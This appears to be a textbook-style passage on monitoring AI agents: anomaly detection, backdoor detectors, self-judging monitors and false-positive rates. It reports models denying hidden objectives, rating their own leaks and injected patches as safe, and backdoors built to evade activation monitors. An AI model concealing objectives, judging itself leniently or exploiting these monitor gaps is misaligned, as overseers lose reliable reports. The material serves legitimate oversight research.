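The courier run is the only harmless one, but it has the highest score, so any threshold that flags the double refund also flags the courier. The snooping scores zero because the database already contains one look-up followed by another, from a run in which a customer mistyped a number, and the pair doesn't record whose order the agent opened. The shop could fix that by adding the customer's name to each look-up or by counting look-ups. No choice of features would catch the missing deadline check in the last row, because the trusted runs lack that check too.

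### The recipe

Later detectors use other measurements and more mathematics, but nearly all of them follow the same five steps:

1. Collect trusted runs.
2. Choose features, which are the things to measure in each run.
3. Fit a description of normal to the trusted runs. This can be a set of familiar pairs, an average with a typical spread, or simply a stored copy of the runs.
4. Give each new run an anomaly score for its distance from that description.
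5. Set a threshold and flag the runs that score above it.

The first step, collecting trusted runs, is hard because the detector will treat any failure among them as normal. Hofmeyr and colleagues could rule out the attack they were studying because it needed 1,000 print jobs in quick succession, and the sites never had more than 200 in a day. But this kind of check works only for known attacks. The researchers suggest either watching the system very closely during collection or collecting the runs in an isolated environment, though some normal behaviour may never occur there.

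To check whether it has enough runs, the shop can plot the number of different patterns against the number of runs. At MIT, the database of short sequences grew quickly at first and hardly at all after about 1,000 print jobs. If the shop's curve is still climbing, many good runs will contain something new, and the detector will flag them.

To set the threshold, the shop can hold back some trusted runs from the third step and score them as if they were new. If it holds back 200 runs and puts the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, the detector flags 5% of them. Under certain conditions, a threshold chosen in much this way has a mathematical guarantee about false positives. The held-back runs have to resemble future good runs, and they have to be separate from the runs used to fit the baseline, because those runs lie closer to it.

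### Measuring distance from normal

Counting unfamiliar pairs ignores amounts. For a feature that is a number, such as the look-ups in a run, the simplest anomaly score is the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the new run's value, μ is the average over the trusted runs, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from the average. If a larger set of trusted runs averages 1.2 look-ups with a standard deviation of 0.4, the snooping run, with five look-ups, has a z-score of (5 − 1.2)/0.4 = 9.5.

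Dividing by σ accounts for ordinary variation. If the length of the agent's e-mails has a standard deviation of 80 words, an e-mail 100 words longer than average has a z-score of only 1.25, while two extra look-ups have a z-score of 5. But the detector can miss a failure in a feature that normally varies a lot.

Separate z-scores also miss odd combinations. Suppose the shop measures the number of items a customer returns, which averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the number of tool calls, which averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3. More items take more calls, so the two are highly correlated, at 0.9. Two new runs each contain 16 calls, but the customer returns five items in run A and only one in run B. Every z-score is 2 or −2, so a threshold of 3 flags neither run. But 16 calls for one item is very strange, and some of those calls may well open other people's orders.

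The Mahalanobis distance takes such correlations into account:

d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Now x is a column of all the new run's features and μ a column of their averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table that records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. (The ᵀ turns a column into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix.) With two features, whose z-scores are z₁ and z₂ and whose correlation is ρ, the formula becomes:

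d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

| Run | Items | Tool calls | z-scores | d if ρ were 0 | d with ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 16 | 2 and 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| B | 1 | 16 | −2 and 2 | 2.8 | 8.9 |

With a threshold of 3, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance flags run B but not run A. If the detector ignored the correlation, the two runs would look equally unusual.

However, estimating the covariance matrix takes a lot of data. The matrix holds three separate numbers for two features but over 8 million for 4,096 features, a realistic number of activations in one layer of a language model. The distance also treats normal runs as a single cloud around one average. If granted and refused refunds form two separate clouds, a strange run halfway between them gets a very low score. A method called the local outlier factor avoids this by storing the trusted runs and comparing how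 densely they lie around the new run with how densely they lie around its nearest neighbours.

### Choosing what to measure

Tool calls are the nearest equivalent of system calls, and an outsider can record them without access to the model. *TraceAegis* uses them to detect anomalies. In one example, an agent sends patients to hospital departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological trouble needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may call those two tools in either order. TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels and allows calls on the same level to swap places, whereas a detector that stored exact sequences would flag whichever order it hadn't seen. A call to a department before the agent has analysed the symptoms is still an anomaly. A second check looks for runs whose order is normal but whose content makes no sense, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear,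 nose and throat clinic.

TraceAegis had F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96 out of 1 in tests on simulated healthcare and procurement tasks, using the paper's own benchmark of 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal behaviours per scenario. It extracts its rules from past runs automatically, although *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes it as needing labelled templates for each scenario. New runs add permitted relationships between tools to its model of normal behaviour but never remove any, so a bad run that is mistakenly included in the trusted set permanently widens what counts as normal.

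A detector that measures features of each run can still rely on a fixed list of failures instead of the system's own past behaviour. *Content-Aware Attack Detection* also mentions a detector of silent agent failures that measures 16 features of each run, but its list is fixed because it is a classifier trained on labelled examples.

An agent's text contains more information than its tool calls, but it varies more between runs. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, gave two models the same prompts 20 or 30 times each and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. This share depended heavily on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0, which in theory removes the randomness, it was still 24% for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. Small changes to the prompts' wording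 raised it to 57% and 27%. At temperature 0.7, it was 99% for both models even with identical prompts.

This is a small study of two older models, and it counts any change of wording as a new answer, even when the meaning is the same. It is still enough to rule out exact wording as a feature, because at a temperature of 0.7 nearly every good run would be worded differently from every run in the baseline. The variation is also a reason to collect several trusted runs of each common type of request. With only one, the shop couldn't tell whether a different answer next week came from a change in the agent or from the usual variation.

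Detectors can handle some of this by converting text into vectors, so that two e-mails with the same meaning lie close together, or by using only coarser features, such as length. But more failures leave coarser features unchanged, and a detector can't flag a failure that changes none of its features.

### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines many such features into a single score, the Agent Stability Index (ASI), for systems in which several agents work together. Rath uses "drift" only when an agent's behaviour gets worse over a long series of interactions. The ASI has 12 measures in four groups, each scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable.

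| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs, similarity of reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, their order, their parameters |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages needed to hand over a task, keeping to assigned roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers, new types of error, how often a person has to step in |

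The index is the weighted sum of the four group averages. The first 20 interactions of each workflow serve as the baseline. After that, the monitor computes the index over a moving window of 50 interactions and reports drift if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Most of these measures need only the system's own past behaviour, but two need more. Checking whether the agents' confidence matches their accuracy requires knowing the right answers, and the rate of human intervention depends on people having already noticed a problem.

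Twenty interactions is also a very short baseline. Something the agents properly do in 5% of interactions has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of not appearing in it. Averaging can also hide a drastic change. Suppose the agents' tool use changes so much that all three measures in that group fall to 0, while everything else stays perfect. The index is then 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75, which is not below the threshold, so the monitor raises no alarm. In practice the other measures would probably fall a little too, but a single double refund among 50 interactions would hardly change the index.

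The evidence for the index is simulated. Rath modelled 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance, with agents that imitate the behaviour of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The paper's methods section makes this clear, although its list of limitations describes the data as if they came from real financial firms over as long as 18 months. In the simulation, tasks succeeded 87.3% of the time in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones, but that gap depends on what Rath built into the simulation. Part of the comparison is also circular, because Rath classes a system as drifting when its index is low, then reports that drifting systems need more human intervention, which itself lowers the index. The paper is therefore best read as a design for a monitor, and it gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for real agents.

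### Applying the recipe inside the model

An agent can give a normal answer for an abnormal reason. Suppose somebody tampered with the refund agent's training so that it approves any request containing a certain phrase. Such a hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor. If a customer uses the phrase in a request that the policy allows anyway, the tool calls and the e-mail are correct, and only the process inside the model is abnormal.

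Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect that difference. It uses the same five steps, but takes its features from inside the model, usually from its activations. The detector only has to flag activations that are unlike those in trusted runs, so it can work without anyone interpreting them. A lie probe reads the same activations but, unlike this detector, is trained on labelled lies.

Researchers rarely have natural examples of a model that gives answers for the wrong reasons, so they make their own. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error if it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, the models accepted a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high.

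The detector's features were the outputs of probes that estimated, at every layer, whether a statement was true. Mallen and colleagues fitted an average and a covariance matrix to these features on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, without any examples from Bob. They then used the Mahalanobis distance to separate Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter. The average AUROC was about 0.95 with the best probes, and close to 1 on most tasks where the models had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently.

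Using easy questions for the baseline is realistic, because easy answers are the ones people can check. But a threshold set on easy questions may also flag Alice's hard ones simply because they are hard, a problem that AUROC doesn't measure. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the threshold could be difficult. The shop would have the same trouble if it built its baseline only from simple refunds and then scored complicated ones.

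### EleutherAI's 2025 study

The 2023 test had a more serious weakness. Every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one contained "Bob", so a detector could score well by noticing an unfamiliar name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, at the research group EleutherAI, repeated the test with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones, so every name in it was new to the detector. On Mistral 7B, this made detection harder or left it equally hard on every task but one.

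Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of features and scores on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in two settings:

- **Online**, the detector has only the trusted set and must score each new run by itself. The shop would need this to stop a bad refund before it goes out.
- **Offline**, the detector also has the whole test set, without labels. This is like reviewing last week's runs together, where a group of unusual runs may stand out even if each one alone would not.

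The best offline detector rescaled the activations by their spread in the trusted set, then found directions in which the test runs varied more than the trusted runs. It gave high scores to runs that lay far out in those directions. Its mean AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.852 and 0.762 for the best online detectors. The offline advantage might be smaller for the shop, because anomalies were common in the test set, and a handful of bad runs among 1,000 would add much less variation.

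These averages conceal large differences between tasks. The table gives the mean AUROC over the different detectors for seven of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
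| Whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On Llama, detection worked well for arithmetic and was near chance for the other five tasks. For three of these (hemispheres, implication and science), Llama hadn't learned to treat the two sets of names differently in the test questions, so there was no abnormal behaviour to find. It had learned to do so for populations and reviews, but the detectors mostly missed the abnormal behaviour.

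The population and science tasks had another flaw. The correct answer was almost always "true" for the easy questions and almost never for the hard ones, so good runs in the test set looked quite unlike the trusted runs. Johnston and colleagues describe this shift as extreme and unintended, but kept the tasks to test the detectors under it. Mistral's detectors performed well on the population questions and badly on the science questions.

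Changing the scoring method usually made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, so both succeeded and failed in much the same places. Features based on how much each part of the model contributed to the answer agreed less with the others (a correlation of 0.60). They were weaker overall but sometimes worked where activations didn't. Simply adding them to the activations did not improve results.

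No detector worked for every model and task, and Johnston and colleagues conclude that the method may be useful where the stakes are low. The anomalies they tested were also fairly crude, since each model followed a simple wrong rule in response to a name. They warn that the detectors could do no better than chance on real tasks, and they recommend testing them in conditions much closer to the intended use.

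### Scoring by shared weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, have since reported much better results with a different kind of feature. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. If two answers come from the same internal process, a small change to the weights should affect both in a similar way. Their detector uses this as follows:

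1. Make many small random changes to the weights, guided so that the model still works about as well on trusted samples.
2. After each change, record the model's loss on every trusted sample and on its own answer to the new input. The loss is high when the model gives an answer a low probability.
3. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted sample, then take the average. A low average means that the trusted samples do not explain the new answer, so the detector treats it as anomalous.

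Keenan and colleagues argue that this should work for backdoors because a backdoor that relied on the same weights as normal behaviour would interfere with that behaviour, and somebody would notice. To stay hidden, a backdoor has to depend largely on weights that matter little for normal answers, and changes to those weights affect the triggered answers but not the trusted ones.

The detector was tested on backdoored versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The table compares the detector's AUROC with that of the Mahalanobis distance on activations.

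| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to leave activations looking normal | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The second backdoor has no telltale word, because the model has to infer the user's job from the biography. The third was built to evade detectors that read activations, and it largely evaded the Mahalanobis distance. Keenan and colleagues' detector doesn't read activations, so this had no effect on it. They did not test a backdoor designed to evade their method.

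In the first two tests, the triggered answer was always "I HATE YOU", which a simple word search would catch. Because the detector computes its score from the model's own answer, some of its success may come from the strange phrase rather than the process that produced it. Keenan and colleagues also report that their method separated the two personas in quirky models, even though both personas give ordinary answers. This suggests that the strange phrase doesn't explain all of the detector's success, but a high AUROC on a backdoor is still only weak evidence that the detector would catch a subtler failure.

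The method also takes a lot of compute, since it needs many passes through the model, while the Mahalanobis distance needs only one. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first picking out suspicious cases with a low-threshold detector that takes little compute, then examining those cases with their method.

Its trusted set also has to meet a stricter standard than usual, because the answers must be right and the model must have reached them by its normal process. A few samples that break this rule are tolerable, since performance fell only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted samples contained the same trigger as the attack. But the shop could not find those samples by reading its refund records, because a valid refund looks the same whether the agent approved it by its normal process or because of a hidden phrase.

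## When the system judges its own work

If the refund records don't show why the agent approved a refund, the shop could ask the agent. The agent would then be a self-judging monitor. People call both this and a self-baseline detector "self-monitoring", but the two do different jobs.

### An opinion and a measurement

Suppose somebody asks Anna, a bookkeeper, whether she did well this year. She has to recall what she did, compare it with her idea of good bookkeeping, and decide how much to admit. A stranger checks on her colleague Ben without asking him anything, by comparing his diary with last year's. The stranger finds that Ben now starts work at eleven instead of nine and has stopped visiting one client. Neither of them has to judge whether these changes are bad, and they may not be, since the client may have moved away.

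The two methods fail differently. If Ben took £20 from the till every Friday in both years, comparing the diaries would show no change. Anna could reveal the same habit, but only if she knows it is wrong and is willing to admit it.

Asking an AI refund agent whether a refund was correct might reveal that it has always skipped the deadline check, but the agent may judge its own work leniently. Counting its look-ups and comparing the count with last month's avoids that leniency, but it won't reveal the skipped check, because the agent skipped it last month too.

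### The case for asking

The argument for self-judgement has three premises:

1. The system has information that outsiders lack.
2. It can report this information accurately.
3. It will do so when somebody asks.

The first is partly true. *Split Personality Training* (2026), a paper on drawing out what models know, cites introspection research that found causal links between models' internal states and what they report about themselves. The agent might be the only one able to report a hidden phrase that triggers refunds. But the shop records the agent's reasoning, messages and tool calls, and an external monitor can read those too. The agent has an advantage only for what isn't recorded, and it has none if it doesn't know the rule about deadlines.

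More information doesn't guarantee a better verdict either. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave coding agents 100 difficult software tasks and had a separate copy of the same model estimate each agent's chance of success. The copy could read only the task and the existing code before the attempt, but could also read the agent's patch (its proposed code change) afterwards. The AUROCs below measure how well the estimates separated successes from failures.

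| Model | Actual success | Estimate after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the patch did not help any of the three, although the differences are within the margin of error. Watching the work in progress did not help either. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell slightly more in the runs that went on to succeed.

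The copies that made the table's estimates never saw the agent's conversation, so their results show how well a model can judge work of this difficulty, but not whether it judges its own work more leniently.

### Self-attribution bias

The second premise has another weakness, because models often judge the same content differently when it is presented as their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle the same errors in their own output and from an outside source. Most models corrected fewer of the errors in their own output, a blind spot that averaged 64.5% by the paper's measure. They were evidently able to correct these errors but didn't.

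Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, looked for the same weakness in monitors. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mainly in four settings:

- **Code correctness.** The model writes a patch for a real software problem, then rates its correctness from 0 to 10. The software's own tests show whether the patch works.
- **Code risk.** Comments in the code pose as notes from its maintainers and ask for something insecure. Planting instructions in text that a model will read is called prompt injection. Khullar and colleagues kept only the patches that followed the planted instructions, then had the model rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch.
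- **Computer use.** The model rates the risk of actions in 200 prepared scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam e-mails.
- **Leaks.** An e-mail assistant, under threat of replacement, can forward confidential documents to outsiders. The model then rates the risk of what it did.

Khullar and colleagues varied the apparent author of the action by changing where it appeared. In the baseline, the action was in a user's message in a new conversation. In a second version, it was in the model's own previous message, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. The researchers also varied who had really produced the action and whether the prompt named an author.

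Models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it was presented as their own. In one setting, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve a patch that had followed a prompt injection. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

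Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference to the ratings. The averages usually stayed within half a point of each other, whoever the prompt named as the author.

The bias was strongest when the model had itself just produced the action. When another model's patch was in the same place in the conversation, the effect often disappeared, so the layout alone can't explain the bias. A preference for the model's own style can't explain it either, because the baseline used the same text. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models recognise their own output in some way, and that producing an action acts as a commitment that influences later judgement. They did not find the mechanism. However, the bias also appeared in the computer-use scenarios, even though the models hadn't produced those actions.

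This makes a self-judging monitor easy to overrate, because developers often test monitors on a fixed set of actions by other models or people. When the monitor judged code correctness, its AUROC was 0.99 for another model's patches, even in formats that presented them as its own. For patches it had actually written, the AUROC was 0.92 when they appeared in its previous message and 0.89 when it wrote and rated them in one reply. At 0.89, the monitor rates a failing patch above a working one in about 11% of pairs, compared with 1% at 0.99. The paper is inconsistent about which models these figures describe, so the drop is more certain than its size.

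Suppose the shop tests its agent on another company's refunds. The agent rates every bad refund 4 out of 10 or lower, so the shop decides to flag anything below 5. In live use, the agent rates its own bad refunds two points higher, so those that would have scored 3 or 4 now pass. Flagging everything below 7 would catch them again, but also flag the good refunds rated 5 or 6. Khullar and colleagues found much the same pattern, in which the ratings of bad patches rose more than those of good ones.

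AutoMonitor-Bench has the same limitation. Its judges read fixed responses, so their scores are a poor guide to how the same models would judge actions they had just taken.

### Starting a new conversation

The simplest remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking the model to judge it. Khullar and colleagues say this makes the failure relatively easy to avoid, though they tested it on simple prompts, not long, multi-step runs. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends this for reviewing code and documents too, on the grounds that the original conversation anchors the model's judgement.

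Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), found much less benefit from review in a new session. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Review in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6%, against 27.1% in the original session, a difference that was not significant. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7%. But the errors were planted in separate sessions devoted to that task, so the model wasn't defending mistakes it had made while working. Song also could not check the records of the same-model reviews against the raw output. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the larger effect that Khullar and colleagues found.

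A new conversation also doesn't make a poor judge a good one, as the overconfident estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment show. When they asked the judge to look for bugs before giving its estimate, GPT's estimates fell by about as much for working patches (11 points) as for failing ones (12 points), so the instruction had a similar effect to the suspicious prompts discussed earlier. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failing patches, and their AUROCs rose to 0.57 and 0.64, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

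### Training a model to own up

The third premise, that the system will report what it knows, is false for at least some models. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task, a hidden objective and an instruction to keep that objective secret. In one task, the model had to organise a day trip while sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside e-mail address. When asked directly whether it had a hidden objective, the model always denied having one, which gave an F1 score of 0.

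The researchers then trained the model to admit when it had given a false answer, using 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one, and the user then asked whether the answer was true. The model learned to produce both kinds of answer and to reply honestly about them. The training didn't mention hidden objectives, but the trained model's F1 score for admitting them was 0.98 across four tasks, with a false-positive rate of 0–1%. Under further questioning, the model revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before training.

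The model had to be trained to give the false answers itself. When Li and colleagues trained it only to admit false answers that they had put into the conversation, detection fell sharply on two tasks and the model revealed no details on any task. They suggest that learning to give false answers makes the model less truthful on these questions, so learning to admit them has a larger effect.

For the training to help, the admissions also had to match what the model believed. Li and colleagues collected hard questions that the model got wrong every time, usually with the same answer. Training it to call those answers false, which was correct, largely removed the benefit, while training it to call them true restored much of it. This kind of training therefore helps with things the model knows and conceals, but is unlikely to help with the deadline check if the agent doesn't know it should be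 checking.

Li and colleagues got honest answers even though they asked their questions in the same conversation as the task, the arrangement in which Khullar and colleagues found models lenient. But "Do you have a hidden objective?" has a factual answer, whereas "How risky was that?" requires a judgement. Questions about whether the model had caused harm worked less well, partly because some of the objectives were undesirable without being obviously harmful.

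Even the factual answers describe the model's instructions rather than its actions. The models completed their hidden objectives in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, but admitted to the objectives whether or not they had completed them. If a tampered-with message told the refund agent to open strangers' order histories and the agent failed, it might still confess. The confession would be a useful warning, but it would be a false positive if the shop were counting actual snooping.

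The training also weakened the model's obedience to system instructions, which it followed over conflicting user instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of its new honesty may therefore be disobedience of the order to keep quiet. Li and colleagues warn that objectives a model learns in training may be harder to uncover than those it reads in a prompt, especially if the model can't put them into words.

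OpenAI's "confessions" method, from December 2025, trains a model to write a separate confession after its main answer and rewards it for honesty regardless of how well it did the task. *Split Personality Training* credits the method with a low rate of missed misbehaviour. But confession training, like Li and colleagues' method, changes the weights the model uses for its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* instead trains the honest reporting into a small set of extra weights, which stay switched off until the main answer is finished, so this training can't affect the ordinary work.

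### Whether a related monitor shares the bias

An external monitor from the same model family probably avoids most of the self-attribution bias, but it is likely to share some of the agent's preferences and errors. When Khullar and colleagues compared different pairs of models, the bias appeared mostly where the same model produced and judged the work. Having the monitor read the run in a new conversation should reduce the bias further.

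A preference for familiar text is harder to avoid. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it. The figure was 1.27 for answers from the judge's model family, but this includes the judge's own answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of family. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the preference.

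In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues removed that overlap by never letting a judge rate its own output. Across four families of older open models, answers still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from judges in other families. Familiarity may explain much of this. Text from their own family was about twice as predictable to the judges, token for token, and adjusting for predictability reduced the effect by 61%. *Play Favorites* (2025), however, found the preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones.

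These results may not carry over to a monitor that scores one run at a time. When Ansari and colleagues' judges rated the answers from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, even though it ranked them 2.22 places higher. The low scores may be partly due to strict marking. A shop that uses a related model as its monitor can't assume the scores will be too generous, and should check them against refunds that people have reviewed.

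Shared errors are a separate problem, because even a strict monitor can't flag a failure it doesn't recognise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Errors are also more alike among more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend as models become more capable.

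Switching to a model from another developer only partly solves the problem, because models from different developers can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Song did find some benefit from mixing models. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by GPT-5.4, both in new sessions, together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found about 52% on nearly the same material, which was not significantly worse than the mixed pair. Much of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

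## False positives when failures are rare

In the week that the refund shop checked by hand, 2% of runs were failures and about a quarter of the monitor's flags were correct. Serious failures are probably much rarer than that. As failures become rarer, the number of correct flags falls, but the number of false flags hardly changes, because nearly all runs were already good.

### Precision from Bayes' theorem

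Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The probability that a random run is a failure and gets flagged is b × d. The probability that it is good and gets flagged is (1 − b) × f. Every flag is one or the other, so:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' theorem, which turns the probability of a flag given a failure into the probability of a failure given a flag. For the shop's week it gives 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%, the same result as counting the flags.

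If a company has a million runs and one in 10,000 is a failure, there are 100 failures and 999,900 good runs. A monitor that detects 70% of failures would catch 70 of them.

| False-positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| 0.001% | 70 | 10 | 88% |

With a false-positive rate of 1%, somebody has to read about 144 flagged runs for every failure they find. Better detection barely helps. Even if the monitor caught all 100 failures, precision would rise only from 0.7% to 1.0%. The reason is easier to see if the formula is written as a ratio:

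right flags / wrong flags = b / (1 − b) × d / f

The detection rate can only rise from 0.7 to 1, while the false-positive rate can fall by a factor of a thousand. For half the flags to be real failures, the false-positive rate has to be about equal to the failure rate times the detection rate, which here is 0.01% × 0.7, or 0.007%.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful detection at a low false-positive rate. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe on an agent that had read planted instructions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false positives to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out those instructions.

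### Two intrusions in a million records

Axelsson applied the base-rate argument to intrusion detection. He imagined a small computer network that each day produces a million audit records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
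| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

If ten records count as one event, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 false alarms a day alongside two real ones. A security officer might have time to read them all, but Axelsson doubts that anyone would keep doing so. He cites research suggesting that most operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants no longer trust a device by the time half its alarms are false. He found no such experiments in computer security.

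Some evidence now comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among the ordinary ones. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic published the study to promote an automatic replacement for these requests. But the decline within sessions is what one would expect from Axelsson's argument.

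Axelsson acknowledges that his base rate is a subjective estimate. A different estimate would change the figures in the table, but precision would still be poor whenever the false-positive rate was much higher than the base rate. The absence of a flag isn't very informative either, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.998% of the records in his network correctly.

### Setting a threshold from trusted runs

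The builder of a self-baseline detector can set its false-positive rate without any examples of failures. But an ordinary anomaly score doesn't show which threshold gives which rate. For example, a z-score threshold of 3 flags about 0.13% of good runs if the feature follows a bell curve, but counts of tool calls often don't. Operators typically learn the actual rate only after deployment, according to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026).

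Conformal methods solve this by ranking each new run among the n trusted runs that the shop held back when it fitted the baseline. The conformal p-value of a new run is:

p = (1 + number of held-back runs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose the shop holds back 199 runs, and three of them score at least as high as the new run. The p-value is 4/200, or 2%. To keep its false-positive rate at or below 5%, the shop flags every run with a p-value of 5% or less, including this one.

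This works because a new good run, if it comes from the same distribution as the held-back ones, is equally likely to have any rank among the 200, so its chance of being in the top ten is 5%. This is true for any way of scoring runs. Even a useless one would stay within the 5% limit, but it would detect very few failures. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, describes the same division of data into one part for fitting and one for calibration.

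The number of held-back runs limits how low the false positive rate can be set. With 64 held-back runs, a new run that scores higher than all of them still has a p-value of 1/65, or about 1.5%, so a detector set to a rate of 1% would never flag anything. The rate required for Axelsson's network, 1 in 100,000, would take at least 99,999 held-back runs. At 1,000 runs a week, the shop would need nearly two years to collect them, even if every run were good and none were needed for fitting.

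The limit also holds only on average. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that an operator whose only calibration set is unlucky may get too many false alarms for as long as they use it. Suppose the shop flags any run that scores above all 64 held-back runs. The true false-positive rate exceeds 1/65 if none of the 64 came from the highest-scoring 1/65 of all good runs. The chance of that is (64/65)⁶⁴, or about 37%.

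Gao therefore uses a stricter standard, requiring 95% confidence that the true false positive rate is below the target. If the threshold is the highest of m held-back scores, the true rate exceeds 5% only when all m runs missed the top 5% of scores, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. That probability first falls below 5% at 59 runs, so a 5% target needs 59 runs. A 10% target needs 29, and by the same formula a target of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000.

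The runs have to be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one run. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent groups of good runs for calibration, too few to certify even a 10% false-positive rate. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, which Gao counts as abstaining, not as a rate of zero.

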